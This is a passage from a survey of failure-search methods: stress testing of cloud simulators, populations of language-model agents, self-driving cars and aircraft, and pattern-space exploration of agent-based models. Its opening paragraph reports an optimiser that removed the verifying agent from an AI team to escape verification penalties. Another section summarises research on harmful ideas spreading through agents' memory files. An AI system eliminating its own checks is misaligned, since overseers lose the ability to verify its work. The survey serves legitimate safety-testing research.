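*Let the Barbarians In* (2025) describes a more obvious case of an optimiser taking a shortcut. An evolutionary search redesigned a team of language-model agents and penalised designs for verification failures. When the search could also change which agents were on the team, it removed the agent that did the verifying, which eliminated both the penalty and the checks.

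### What one service metric leaves out

In the unserved share, every user who gets machines counts as served, even if the user waited for days, received the minimum after asking for many, or had the machines fail soon after they started.

Like the total catch in the fishery, the share hides inequality, for example if the cloud always turns away the same kind of customer. *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (Gallego, 2026) gives some evidence that this matters. In that paper, an AI agent redesigned a program that writes strategies for players in two games about cooperation. The agent added an explicit fairness mechanism when its objective was the payoff of the worst-off player, but never when its objective was overall efficiency.

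The unserved share also leaves out cost. Mills and colleagues note that turning users away lowers the cloud's revenue, but one large customer may bring in more revenue than fifty small ones. An operator could also get the share close to zero by buying far more computers than the service can pay for.

Slow damage is harder to detect. A cloud in which orphans accumulate looks healthy until it is nearly full, so a run that ends just before that point gets a good score. Even after service stops, the share rises only when users give up, which takes days. The 90-minute limit makes this worse because it could end a run before the simulated period is over. Recording the number of orphans over time would reveal the damage earlier, but testers can do this only if they already know about orphans.

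Mills and colleagues proposed future searches with other objectives to find other kinds of failure. Mills still listed these searches as future work in 2016.

Netflix monitors the health of its video service with a different measure, which Netflix's *SPS* (2015) defines as "starts per second", the rate at which streams begin. In each region, the rate peaks in the evening and is lowest in the early morning. This pattern is regular enough to predict, so a fall below the prediction suggests a problem, whatever the cause. Impatience alone would not distort this measure as it does Koala's, because it counts streams that start, not people who leave. The distinction between starts and attempts matters, as it does for goodput, because users who retry add attempts. Streaming Learning Center's *Netflix’s Masterclass* mentions a tenfold increase in load from such retries.

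The raw rate would be a poor search objective, however, because a falsifier that could vary the time of day would lower the rate by simulating four in the morning, when demand is low. The tester would have to measure how far the rate falls below that of an undisturbed run with the same demand. Netflix predicts the rate from past traffic, but a new agent ecosystem has no past traffic to use.

### Optimisers and populations of language-model agents

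Researchers have begun to run optimisers against population metrics of language-model agents. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a failure search, looking for ideas that spread because each agent that adopts one passes it on. The disturbance is the text of one agent's instructions, so a language model rewrites it each generation, whereas Koala's search swapped and flipped bits. The score is how well the idea spreads to the other agents.

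In one setting, six agents work on a shared software project. An agent counts as affected only if, at the end, its own memory file clearly advocates the idea. The search found ideas that spread, including some harmful ones, though these generally spread less well. A brief warning in the agents' instructions stopped nearly all of them.

How far an idea spread depended on the conditions in which the search had scored it. Ideas that evolved in a group where the first agent could message everyone did poorly when it could reach only one other agent. In a second setting, agents met in pairs and passed the idea along a chain. The search scored ideas on two-step chains, and many high-scoring ideas lost their original content on longer chains, even when an altered version kept spreading. A tester who searches with short simulations therefore has to rerun the best ideas in full-length simulations.

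Other searches try to improve a population. Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, evolved rules of conduct for six agents that gather resources while an overseer removes the least productive one every ten turns. The objective was

S = max(0, 0.5 × productivity + 0.3 × survival − 0.2 × conflict),

with each part between 0 and 1. The evolved rules reached 0.556, compared with 0.249 for a set based on being helpful, harmless and honest, and 0.332 for rules that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote with knowledge of the objective.

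A tester could turn this into a failure search by minimising S, but would first have to remove the floor at zero. Agents told to sabotage and hoard had no survivors, scored 0.131 for productivity and lost the maximum 0.2 for conflict. Their total was −0.069, but the floor raises this to 0, so the search could not distinguish them from a group that did even worse.

Luck can also affect which result the search selects. Kumar and colleagues ran each set of rules only twice during the search, and the best score was 0.577, but the final rules averaged 0.556 over ten runs. In a failure search, the worst scenario's score may likewise be partly due to an unlucky run, so researchers need to rerun the scenario before treating that score as typical.

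*Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Tan, 2026), a follow-up, shows that the result of such a search can depend on the incentives at the time. Six agents decided how many tokens to put into a shared pool, which the simulator multiplied and divided among them. The evolved rules required them to contribute everything and punish anyone who did not. With a multiplier of 1.5, groups with these rules scored 0.470, compared with 0.332 for groups without rules. With a multiplier of 0.75, contributing destroys value, and groups with the evolved rules scored 0.477, compared with 0.513 without rules. The evolved rules went from the best method to the worst even though their score barely changed. A safeguard that survives a failure search therefore needs a new search when the incentives change.

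In *LLM Economist* (2025), a language model similarly adjusts tax rates to raise the welfare of simulated workers. *FLARE* (Hui, Li and colleagues, 2026) does search for failures, but its objective is coverage, the share of the agents' possible behaviours and interactions that its tests have triggered. It found 56 previously unknown failures specific to teams of agents in 16 open-source applications. Coverage works well for a small team with a defined job, whose code indicates what each agent should do, but it doesn't directly guide the search towards a state in which most of a large population goes without service.

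The main obstacle to a search on Koala's scale is the amount of computation it needs. *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (2026) proposes automated searches for weaknesses in populations of agents, but calls simulations too expensive for systematic exploration. If each run took four hours, like a full run of the simulated fishery with an open-weight model, Koala's 500 generations would take 83 days with 200 runs in parallel. But Koala's search had come within one percentage point of its worst result by generation 7, which would take 28 hours. Repeating each scenario to average out the agents' varying behaviour would multiply both times, unless the repeats ran in parallel on additional computers.

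## Failures that could not have been avoided: simulated car crashes

Koala's impatient users raised the unserved share even though the cloud had no clear flaw. Researchers who test self-driving cars had a similar problem when they specified only "no collision". In many of the crashes their searches found, a pedestrian had walked into a car that could not avoid the collision.

### A reward for likely crashes

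The method was *adaptive stress testing*, which engineers first used on aircraft collision avoidance systems. It looks for the most likely sequence of disturbances that ends in a failure. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) explains that likelihood matters because a search can almost always reach some failure. An oncoming car, for example, can swerve into any lane at the last moment. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) points out that the likelihood of the most likely failure is also an upper bound on the likelihood of any other.

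At each step of the simulation, a search program chooses a disturbance and receives a reward. It learns to maximise the total, so a high score is bad news for the tested system, the reverse of robustness. Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, used this reward for a car approaching a pedestrian crossing:

| Situation | Reward |
|---|---|
| The car hits a pedestrian | 0 |
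| Time runs out without a collision | −10,000 − 1,000 × distance from the car to the nearest pedestrian |
| Any other step | −log(1 + M) |

M is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a disturbance is from the average one relative to normal variation. The distance term steers the search towards near misses, as robustness does, and the penalty at each step steers it towards ordinary behaviour.

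The car aimed for 25 mph and slowed for the nearest pedestrian in the road, but ignored anyone who had not yet stepped off the kerb. The search controlled each pedestrian's acceleration and the errors in the car's measurements of where the pedestrian was and how fast they were moving. In the model of normal behaviour, pedestrians on average kept walking in a straight line. These are the crashes that the better of two search programs found:

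| Start | What happened | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian at the edge of the road | The pedestrian walked into the road and turned towards the car | −62 |
| One pedestrian two metres further back | The pedestrian walked almost straight ahead and the car hit them | −1.7 |
| Two pedestrians | One of them turned towards the car | −52 |

Koren and colleagues blame the pedestrian for the first and third crashes, which they say offer the designer no insight. They blame the car for the second because it should have looked beyond the kerb.

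The second crash was also by far the most likely, since the pedestrian did almost nothing unusual. Favouring likely disturbances therefore helps to find useful failures, but it can't rule out useless ones. In a run of 100 steps, the step penalties would have to average 100 to outweigh the penalty of 10,000 for not crashing, which requires an M of about 10⁴³. In practice, then, any crash scores better than no crash, and if the only way to cause one is for a pedestrian to charge at the car, the search will return that crash.

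### Fault and variety in the reward

Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, changed the reward in two ways. The first was meant to favour crashes in which the car had driven badly. They judged this by *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS), a set of driving rules that would prevent all collisions if everyone followed them. RSS defines a safe distance between two road users. If both are moving in the same direction, it is

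d = max(0, v₁r + ½ar² + (v₁ + ar)² ÷ 2b − v₂² ÷ 2B).

Here v₁ is the speed of the rear car and v₂ is the speed of the front car. The rear car may accelerate at up to a during its response time r, and must then brake at a rate of at least b. B is the hardest braking expected of the front car.

Corso and colleagues set the response time r to zero and both braking rates to 0.7 times the acceleration of gravity. For a car at 25 mph and a pedestrian with no speed along the road, the safe distance d is then 9.1 metres, but it would be 19 metres with a response time of 0.75 seconds. The choice of response time matters because the car can break the rules only once it is too close to the pedestrian both along the road and across it. From then on, RSS classifies the car's response at each step as proper or improper.

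The new reward counted a collision as a failure only if the share of improper steps exceeded a threshold. It also replaced the distance term with one based on that share. Corso and colleagues trained a search program with each reward on a crossing with one pedestrian, then sampled 1,000 runs from each and kept the collisions. With the original reward, the car was not at fault in the most common type of crash. In one example, a pedestrian walked into the side of the car as it drove past. With the new reward, every crash included some improper driving, and in most the car drove improperly for more than a quarter of the run. In one of these, sensor errors kept the car from stopping for a pedestrian who walked out in front of it.

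This result shows that a search can follow a rule about fault. It is weaker evidence that the rule selects the right crashes, because the share of improper steps was both part of the reward and the measure of success.

The second change addressed repetition. Corso and colleagues divided each path into n segments and replaced each segment with its central point cᵢ. The dissimilarity of two paths is the average distance between matching points:

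D = (1/n) Σᵢ |cᵢ − cᵢ′|.

Instead of zero, a crash now earned a reward proportional to its average dissimilarity from the best crashes found so far. The test had two cars, one behind the other, and two pedestrians. Coming within half a metre counted as a failure, and each search returned its top 25:

| Type of failure | Original reward | With dissimilarity |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian moves too close to a car | 25 | 15 |
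| Car moves too close to a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
| Second car moves too close to the first | 0 | 6 |

With the same number of iterations, the search found two types of failure under the new reward that it had missed under the original. However, pedestrians caused 15 of the 25 failures. Dissimilarity depends only on the paths, so two pedestrians who walk into a stopped car from different directions can count as different failures. Corso and colleagues tested the two changes separately and left combining them to future work.

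### From fault to avoidability

A car may have been able to avoid a crash that was not its fault. Waymo, which operates self-driving taxis, tests its cars in conflicts that other road users start and that require urgent evasive action, as Kusano, Beatty and colleagues describe in *Collision avoidance testing of the Waymo automated driving system*. A search limited to crashes that are the car's fault would skip many of these conflicts.

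Adaptive stress testing is still in use, for example on ships in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026). For cars, recent work often asks whether another driver would have avoided the same crash. Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, attribute a crash to the tested car if

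C(tested car) = 1 and C(reference driver) = 0,

where C is 1 if there is a collision. To check this, they keep the other vehicle's movements fixed and replay the encounter with the reference driver's braking in place of the tested car's. Their main reference is a model of a careful and competent driver from a United Nations regulation. It reacts after 0.75 seconds and brakes at up to 6 m/s².

By this test, 88.7% of the 408 crashes that their method generated on city streets were attributable to the tested car. For three other methods, the share ranged from 7.3% to 44.8%. The result is encouraging because the published reward does not refer to the reference driver. The attacking vehicle is rewarded for approaching steadily and colliding, and attribution is checked afterwards. A gradual approach apparently leaves a competent driver time to brake.

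However, checking only afterwards whether a crash was avoidable can waste the search. *Generating Avoidable Collision Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, by Calò, Arcaini and colleagues, compares two approaches. The first searches for a crash and then for a configuration of the car that would avoid it. In experiments, this sometimes found no avoidable crashes, because the initial search had converged on crashes too severe for any configuration to prevent. The second approach searches for the crash and the configuration together, and it found more avoidable crashes.

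### The condition for a population

A falsifier told to collapse a fishery can do so by removing the fish. To exclude such failures, a tester can require that a *reference policy*, a chosen way for the agents to behave, would survive the same disturbance:

minimise ρ(tested agents, d) over all disturbances d
subject to ρ(reference policy, d) > 0.

Here ρ is the robustness of the run. This is the *avoidability condition*.

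Take the GovSim lake again, with five agents that catch 10 tons each whenever they can. As in Rehm's version, each needs 7 tons a month, and here each starts with 7 tons saved. The disturbance is a sudden loss of fish before the first month. The table compares these agents with two reference policies:

| Fish left | Tested agents | Take 7 tons each every month | Also skip the first month if the stock is below 70 |
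|---|---|---|---|
| 90 tons | Lake empty in month 4 | Survives | Survives |
| 50 tons | Lake empty in month 1 | Fails | Survives |
| 20 tons | Lake empty in month 1 | Fails | Fails |
| 0 tons | Lake empty from the start | Fails | Fails |

For the specification "the stock is always at least 5", the tested agents score −5 in every row, so the score does not rank the first row above the last. The condition rejects the last row under either policy and keeps the first, in which the agents failed to adjust to a modest loss. The condition can also save computing time, because a reference policy may be only a few lines of code. The tester can run that policy first and simulate the language-model agents only if the policy avoids the failure.

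The reference policy usually has to replace all the agents at once. Suppose five agents each take 12 tons a month from a lake that starts full. If one takes 7 instead, the total is still 55 tons a month and the lake still empties in the fourth month. Replacing one agent at a time with a careful one would therefore not identify any agent as the cause of the collapse, although replacing all five would have prevented it. When the agents have different owners, a tester may be able to change only some of them, and should then also check whether replacing those would have been enough to prevent the failure.

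Another way to meet the condition is to choose an environment in which a good outcome is always possible. Fu and colleagues did this in FRAIL, but the guarantee would no longer hold if a falsifier could change the game's parameters. For example, if the falsifier cut the return on the bank's long-term assets from 1.131 to below about 1.034, the bank would be insolvent even if no one withdrew.

### Comparing two systems under stress

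*Differential stress testing* puts a similar condition into the reward. Lee and colleagues ran two aircraft simulators side by side. In one, the aircraft used a prototype of ACAS X, a new collision avoidance system, and in the other they used its predecessor, TCAS. A failure was a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

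Let F be the bonus for a failure, and d₁ and d₂ the closest distances between aircraft in the ACAS X and TCAS simulators. Apart from a term that favours likely disturbances, the reward is:

| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| Only ACAS X fails | F + d₂ |
| Neither fails | d₂ − d₁ |
| Both fail | 0 |
| Only TCAS fails | −F − d₁ |

TCAS is the reference policy. If F is large enough, the highest reward goes to runs in which only ACAS X, the tested system, fails. Before any failure, the search can make progress by bringing the ACAS X aircraft closer together while keeping the TCAS aircraft apart. Unlike the avoidability condition, the reward adds the two results together, so if F were too small, a run with no failure but a large difference in distance could score higher than a run in which only ACAS X failed.

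From 2,700 starting situations, the search returned 27,000 flight paths, 28 of which contained a near collision under ACAS X but not under TCAS. A search for the reverse found 39. Lee and colleagues judged all 28 to be operationally rare, but they still revealed a trade-off. ACAS X waits longer before alerting pilots, which avoids needless alerts but can leave too little time when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast.

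The two simulators use the same random seed, but this gives them the same disturbances only while the two systems behave alike. Once they diverge, pilots in one simulator may turn when those in the other don't. Xiao and colleagues' replay keeps the other vehicle's path fixed, which gives a cleaner comparison but assumes that its driver would not react to the reference driver's braking. Neither method fully solves the problem for agents that respond to one another, because a tester can fix the external shocks but the agents' messages will change along with their behaviour.

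### When the environment needs to change

One objection to the avoidability condition is that the choice of reference policy is a judgement, and Xiao and colleagues' results support this objection. They repeated their check with two other reference drivers, a Japanese model and one based on RSS. The share of crashes attributable to the tested car was 79.7% with the first and 97.1% with the second, so a tester would discard between 2.9% and 20.3% of crashes as unavoidable, depending on the reference driver. All three reference drivers avoided 73.8% of the crashes, and 2.2% were avoided by none of them.

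If a reference policy survives, the failure was avoidable, but if it fails, a different policy might still have survived. The reference drivers only brake, so steering might have prevented some of the crashes they could not avoid. Xiao and colleagues therefore describe their 88.7% as a lower bound. *Generating and Characterizing Scenarios for Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, by Ghodsi, Hari and colleagues, generates a set of possible paths and identifies all the safe ones, so it does not rely on a single driver. A population usually has too many combinations of behaviour to list, but a tester can try several reference policies and keep a failure if any of them survives. Each policy should use only information that the agents would have had, because one that knows the shock in advance could make almost any failure look avoidable.

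Whether a failure counts as avoidable also depends on when the reference policy takes over. *Teach-to-Crash* (Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim, 2026) classifies a crash as avoidable if, at any moment in the last two seconds before it, the car had five metres of free space to one side or enough clear road ahead to stop. The paper describes these thresholds as heuristic. The share of avoidable crashes was 39.8% in one set-up and 80.3% in another that controlled the car's speed differently. A car that drives too fast can make a crash unavoidable well before those two seconds. Similarly, a policy that takes over a fishery when only 8 tons of fish are left may be unable to feed anyone, even if the agents caused the shortage.

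The second part of the objection is that discarding unavoidable failures can hide a need to redesign the environment. Lee and colleagues found an example when they tested ACAS X with three aircraft. Aircraft coordinate in pairs, with one climbing and the other descending. In rare cases, all three received conflicting messages and were told to follow the same climb rate, so they drew closer without gaining vertical separation. The ACAS X and TCAS teams were both working on this problem. If both systems failed in the same encounter, a differential test would give that encounter a reward of zero, which would steer the search elsewhere. The ordinary search found the problem because it didn't compare ACAS X with a reference policy.

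In the harshest version of Rehm's fishery simulation, a reference policy limited to monthly catches would have failed, so the tester would have discarded every run. Yet adding a shared reserve let some groups keep all their members. In the example with the sudden loss of fish, giving each agent a second month of savings would let a policy that skips two months of fishing survive with only 20 tons left. Similarly, a lower speed limit that halved the car's speed from 25 mph would reduce the safe distance from 9.1 metres to 2.3 metres.

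Even when a failure is avoidable, the right fix may be to change the environment rather than the agents. In FRAIL, coalitions of depositors prevented most of the bank failures without any change to the models.

The objection is a good reason not to discard failures, but the condition is still useful for sorting them. A tester can run one search for failures that the reference policy avoids, which may reveal faults in the agents, and another for the smallest disturbance that defeats the reference policy. The second search is a reverse stress test of the environment, and its results should go to whoever sets the fishing limits, the bank's reserves or the rules for coordinating aircraft. Some failures belong in neither group because they come from errors in the simulation. *KG-ASG* (2026), another method for generating crashes, rejects crashes that depend on abnormal acceleration or driving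 off the road. A fishery simulator needs similar checks, such as rejecting any run in which the fish stock becomes negative.

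## Searching for failures that were not named in advance

A falsifier that is given a formula for an empty lake can search for that outcome, but it would find a failure that nobody thought to write down only by accident. Researchers who simulate cities, economies and animal groups have a similar problem, because they want to know what a model can produce besides the behaviour they built it to reproduce. Some of their search methods replace the definition of failure with something easier to supply, such as an example of a normal run or a list of quantities to measure.

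### Departures from an accepted forecast

World3 is a computer model of the world's population, industry, food and resources from 1900 to 2100. In its standard run, nonrenewable resources run out by the middle of the 21st century, and industry, food and population then decline steeply (Hayes, 2012). *Active Nonlinear Tests (ANTs) of Complex Simulation Models* (Miller, 1998) tests World3 with a search program designed to "break" a model's conclusions.

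The program stays near the model's accepted settings and looks for the combination that changes the result most. If y(p) is a forecast under settings p, such as the population in 2100, and p₀ stands for the accepted settings, the search is in outline

maximise |y(p) − y(p₀)| over settings p close to p₀.

For this objective, the tester supplies a run that counts as normal and a limit on how far the settings may change. The objective contains no threshold or description of a failure.

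The program changes many settings at once because their effects can combine. Suppose each agent that holds an error passes it to 20 others, each of which has a 4.5% chance of adopting it. The reproduction number is then 0.9, and the average outbreak reaches 10 agents. Raising either figure by a tenth increases the reproduction number to 0.99 and the average outbreak to 100 agents. Raising both increases the reproduction number to 1.09, and the outbreak can spread through the whole population. A tester who changed one setting at a time would miss this combined effect. In World3, Miller found small but powerful nonlinear effects of this general kind, which may point to weaknesses in the model's design.

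A run can differ greatly from the normal one without being a failure. World3's standard run ends in decline, so the run that differs most from it could be one in which the population keeps growing. Similarly, if the tester of Rehm's fishery took as normal a run in which most of the agents starve, the search's most extreme finding might be a group that feeds everyone.

### Named patterns and invented measures

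In *Finding Forms of Flocking*, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2010) searched for particular patterns in flocks of simulated birds. Each bird turns away from any neighbour that is too close. Otherwise it turns to match its neighbours' direction and to approach their average position. No bird leads, so the flock's shape and direction are properties of the group, like a bank run or a price crash. Five settings control how far the birds see, how much space they keep and how sharply they turn under each rule.

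The patterns began as words. "Convergence" meant that all the birds end up flying the same way, and to search for it Stonedahl and Wilensky minimised

f = sd(vₓ) + sd(v_y)

after 75 time steps. Here sd is the standard deviation across birds, and vₓ and v_y are the horizontal and vertical parts of a bird's velocity. They then maximised the same number to find flocks that do not converge. A few invented flocks, all flying at a speed of 1, show what it measures:

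| Directions of flight | f |
|---|---|
| All birds north | 0 |
| Half north, half south | 1.00 |
| Half north-east, half south-west | 1.41 |
| Evenly spread over all directions | 1.41 |

The formula works well for finding convergence, because only a fully aligned flock scores zero. It is less suitable for the opposite search, since two orderly flocks on opposite courses can score the same as complete disorder. Turning both flocks by 45 degrees also changes their score from 1.00 to 1.41.

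Another measure, for volatility, was the standard deviation of the flock's average velocity between steps 400 and 500, again added over the two directions. A flock flying in steady circles scores up to 1.41, while one that suddenly reverses course halfway through scores only 1. A tester who applied the same idea to prices to look for crashes might find regular daily cycles instead.

Each search could use 12,000 runs and scored every combination of settings by its average over five runs. A genetic algorithm ended with better scores than hill climbing and random sampling for both convergence and volatility. All three methods quickly found non-convergence, because many settings produce it. The results also helped explain the patterns. For example, if the birds are set to keep farther apart than they can see, each turns away from every bird it detects and the flock never aligns.

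Stonedahl and Wilensky also searched for V-shaped formations, which are harder to define. The notes to NetLogo's *Flocking Vee Formations*, one of the two models they used, mention lopsided vees, diagonal lines and inverted vees. A scoring program has to rank these shapes, although the word "vee" does not determine which is closest to a true vee.

### Variety as the objective

Chérel, Cottineau and Reuillon (2015), in *Beyond Corroboration*, raise three objections to using Miller's approach to find unexpected behaviour. The approach covers only a small region of the possible settings. It needs a target pattern to compare other patterns against. It also pursues a single objective, so it narrows towards one region, whereas the tester wants to find every kind of unexpected behaviour in one search.

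The small region matters less if the tester knows how the operators will set up an agent ecosystem, because failures near those settings are the most urgent. The narrowing is more serious. When Mills and colleagues encountered it with the Koala cloud simulator, they had to exclude the known failure by hand before searching again.

Chérel and colleagues' alternative, *Pattern Space Exploration* (PSE), has no target. The tester chooses a few outcome measures and divides the range of each into steps, which splits the space of possible outcomes into cells. A *pattern* is a combination of values on these measures, and two runs in the same cell count as the same pattern. The search then works as follows:

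1. It draws a first set of parameter combinations at random.
2. It simulates each combination, finds the cell that the outcome falls into, and adds one to that cell's count.
3. If a cell holds several combinations, it keeps one of them at random and discards the others.
4. To choose a parent, it picks two of the remaining combinations at random and takes the one whose cell has the lower count. It does this twice.
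5. It mixes the two parents' parameters, changes the result slightly, and returns to step 2.

A combination from a cell with 3 visits therefore ranks above one from a cell with 400. Breeding from rare outcomes raises the chance of reaching cells the search has not yet visited. Corso and colleagues' reward for dissimilar paths had a related aim, but it applied only to crashes.

PSE is a form of *novelty search*, which usually scores a run by its average distance from the most similar earlier runs. With several measures, that distance has the scale problem. Cells avoid it because each measure has its own step size. Cell counts are also quicker to update, and the number of cells visited is a simple indicator of progress.

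The fishery shows why breeding from rare outcomes can help. Suppose the search sets the group's total monthly catch and measures the tons of fish left in the lake after twelve months. Any steady total up to 50 tons leaves the lake full. If the total is 50 + d tons, the shortfall below 100 roughly doubles each month and reaches 8,190 × d by the end of the year. Only totals between 50 and about 50.012 tons therefore leave the lake partly full. A tester who tried every whole number of tons would see only full or empty lakes. PSE also has to land in that narrow range by luck, but it then keeps breeding from there because the cell has so few visits.

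### Five kinds of flock

Chérel and colleagues first tested PSE on a flocking model whose behaviour physicists had already classified. The birds can move independently like a gas, hold fixed positions in the flock like a solid, or move around within it like a liquid. Solid and liquid flocks can each travel or stay in place, which makes five kinds of behaviour.

The model had 128 birds and five free parameters. The three outcome measures were the size of the largest cluster, how much neighbouring birds moved relative to one another, and the birds' average velocity. PSE ran each of 100,000 parameter combinations 100 times, or 10 million simulations in all, and recorded the median of each measure for each combination.

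PSE found all five kinds of behaviour, and ten repetitions of the search gave similar results. Chérel and colleagues compared it with three ways of choosing parameter combinations in advance. A regular grid tries evenly spaced values of every parameter, so ten values for each of the five parameters give 100,000 combinations. Latin hypercube and Sobol sampling are less rigid ways to spread points evenly. PSE found more patterns than any of the three and missed only a few that they found. Fast, cohesive flocks that were contracting were hard to find with Latin hypercube and Sobol sampling, and the grid missed many of the patterns in which birds moved apart.

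The comparison clearly favours PSE, but the number of patterns depends on cell size. Cluster size had steps of one bird, while average velocity had only about five steps across its range. Flocks of 100 and 101 birds therefore counted as different patterns even if they behaved alike. The five known behaviours are a better check because physicists had defined them independently of PSE, though each covers many cells.

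If each run with language-model agents takes four hours, 10 million runs would take 40 million computer-hours. A tester would need far fewer repetitions, larger cells, or simple stand-ins for the agents during most of the search.

### What a model of Soviet cities could produce

Chérel and colleagues then applied PSE to MARIUS, a model of 1,145 cities in the former Soviet Union that trade with one another and grow or shrink as their wealth changes. Each simulation covers the 30 years from 1959. With suitable parameters, MARIUS reproduces the historical record, in which the population grew and became more concentrated in large cities.

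The outcome measures were the inequality of city sizes, the change in total population, and how often growth turned into decline or decline into growth. PSE varied eight parameters over deliberately wide ranges. Chérel and colleagues had census data for the outcomes but little evidence about the parameters, so they preferred to judge the ranges by the resulting patterns. About 36 million simulations took a week on a large computing grid and produced 4,555 patterns.

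These included all four combinations of growth or decline with rising or falling inequality, within historically plausible limits. Many other patterns lay far outside those limits. Chérel and colleagues examined nine by hand, among them these five:

| Population change, from 84 million | What happened | Their judgement |
|---|---|---|
| +383 million | The 100 largest cities grew while small ones lost people | Unlikely |
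| +81 million | All the growth took place in small cities | Contrary to recent trends, but possible if large cities become too congested |
| −68 million | Most cities lost at least nine-tenths of their people within eleven years | Evidence against the model |
| +500 million or more | The model gave trade between cities an excessive reward | Parameter range too wide |
| −41 million | A few large cities grew while the rest shrank | Possible future, but from unlikely parameter values |

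PSE treated all five alike, as outcomes that had rarely occurred before. Sorting them into model errors, bad parameter ranges and possible futures required knowledge of how cities develop. In an agent ecosystem, a strange pattern could be a systemic failure, a bug in the simulator or a harmless way of getting the work done.

The search found no new patterns after about 150,000 of its 400,000 computer-hours. MARIUS may be unable to produce any others, or the remaining patterns may come from tiny regions of the parameter space. Chérel and colleagues warn against assuming that none remain.

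They also counted any growth above 500 million as exactly 500 million, to keep the search from pursuing ever larger numbers. All booms above that limit therefore fall in the cells at the edge. Such a limit is convenient for growth but risky for losses, because it could put a serious failure and a catastrophic one in the same cell.

### Failures that move none of the measures

PSE does not need a definition of failure, but the tester still chooses what to measure. In one of the two earlier fishing groups, the agents caught 10 tons each, and in the other they caught 42, 2, 2, 2 and 2 tons. If the tester measures only the stock and the total catch, both groups fall into the same cell. PSE then keeps one of them at random, so it may discard the unequal group after finding it.

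A tester has to think of inequality before adding a measure of it. Adding every measure that might matter is also impractical. If each measure is divided into ten steps, three measures give 1,000 cells and six give a million. Chérel and colleagues recommend two or three measures, which are also easy to plot.

Some failures are hard to measure. For example, measures of message volume and completed tasks could put the nine-day exchange in *Agents of Chaos* in the same cell as a quiet week of useful work.

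The tester can reduce the danger by saving the full trace of every run, or at least the random seed and settings needed to repeat it. If someone later thinks of a new measure, a program can apply it to the old runs. The measure won't have guided the search, but it may reveal failures that occurred in those runs and went unnoticed.

### Rare collapses behind a healthy median

The median creates another blind spot. Suppose a fishery ends the year with a full lake in 95 of 100 runs under some disturbance and with an empty one in the other five:

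| Summary of the 100 runs | No collapses | Five collapses |
|---|---|---|
| Median stock | 100 tons | 100 tons |
| Average stock | 100 tons | 95 tons |
| Lowest stock | 100 tons | 0 tons |
| Share of runs with an empty lake | 0% | 5% |

Judged by the median, the disturbance looks harmless, and it would until about half of the runs collapsed. The average, which Stonedahl and Wilensky used, falls by only 5 tons. If the cells are 10 tons wide, the averages with and without the disturbance can fall in the same cell.

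Separate medians for each measure can also describe a run that never happened. Suppose a disturbance empties a shared resource in a third of the runs, stops all lending in another third and starts a retry storm in the rest. Every run has failed, but each measure is healthy in two-thirds of the runs, so all three medians are healthy.

The median suited Chérel and colleagues' purpose of mapping a flock's typical behaviour. A tester looking for failures can instead assign each run to a cell separately, so that rare outcomes get their own cells. The search should then repeat promising settings to estimate how often they lead to failure. Alternatively, the tester can add the lowest value or the spread between runs as a measure. Neither approach requires a definition of collapse, although the tester still has to choose which quantity to measure.

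All of these depend on having enough runs. If a collapse occurs in 5% of runs, at least one will appear in 99% of batches of 100 runs but in only 23% of batches of five.

### Newer ways to choose the measures

Most recent work uses *quality-diversity* search, which looks for solutions that are both varied and good. Its standard algorithm, MAP-Elites, divides the outcomes into cells as PSE does, but keeps the best solution in each cell instead of a random one. A failure search could keep the run with the lowest robustness. In the fishery, if the score were based on the smallest catch, the search would keep the unequal group over the equal one in the same cell. This combines a search for variety with a formula for the failures the tester can already name.

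Researchers have applied such searches to agents that compete. *DEI* (2026) evolves programs that fight one another in a shared computer memory. Its two measures are the share of the memory that a program touches and the length of its code multiplied by its average lifespan. People chose both measures, as in PSE. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) covers MADRID, which uses MAP-Elites in multi-agent settings, and notes that Mix-ME, an earlier multi-agent extension of MAP-Elites, handles only fully cooperative agents. Mix-ME would therefore not apply to most ecosystems of agents with different owners.

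Other work leaves the tester with fewer choices to make. *Dominated Novelty Search* (2025) uses no fixed grid or preset limits, so it would not need a cap like the one on population growth in MARIUS. It outperformed existing quality-diversity methods on standard benchmarks and kept its advantage when there were many measures. This is promising for testers who can't decide among measures, although the benchmarks did not involve populations of language-model agents.

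A program can also learn its own measures. *Discovery and Deployment of Emergent Robot Swarm Behaviors via Representation Learning* (2025) records a video of each simulated robot swarm, uses a trained model to turn the video into a list of numbers, and rewards swarms whose numbers differ from all earlier ones. Nobody has to choose measures such as clustering or speed beforehand. But the program can only detect differences that the video shows and the model retains. For language-model agents, the equivalent input would be their messages and actions, and the search might well reward novel wording instead of novel outcomes.

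In *Autonomously Acquiring Robot Manipulation Skills with Language-Driven Quality-Diversity* (2026), a language model proposes both the measures and the scores that guide the search. Each proposed set of measures gets its own grid, and each new attempt competes in all of the grids. Six measures with ten steps each need only 60 cells if each measure has its own grid, compared with a million in a single combined grid. However, separate grids do not capture unusual combinations of ordinary values, such as high throughput with low goodput.

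A tester could easily collect hundreds of suggested measures for an agent ecosystem by asking a model, but it is harder to judge whether they are the right ones. The robot paper treats the condition for success as relatively easy to write, which is reasonable when a robot has to handle an object. Nobody has yet managed to state that condition for a market or an office full of agents.

### Learning normal behaviour from traces

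A program can also write the formulas. Along with their logic for counting agents, Xu and Julius designed a method that learns such formulas from recorded movements, and they applied it to a football match. The user supplies a template, such as "whenever A happens, B follows", and the program searches for the thresholds and time windows that best fit the recordings. It also works out which agents belong to the same subgroup.

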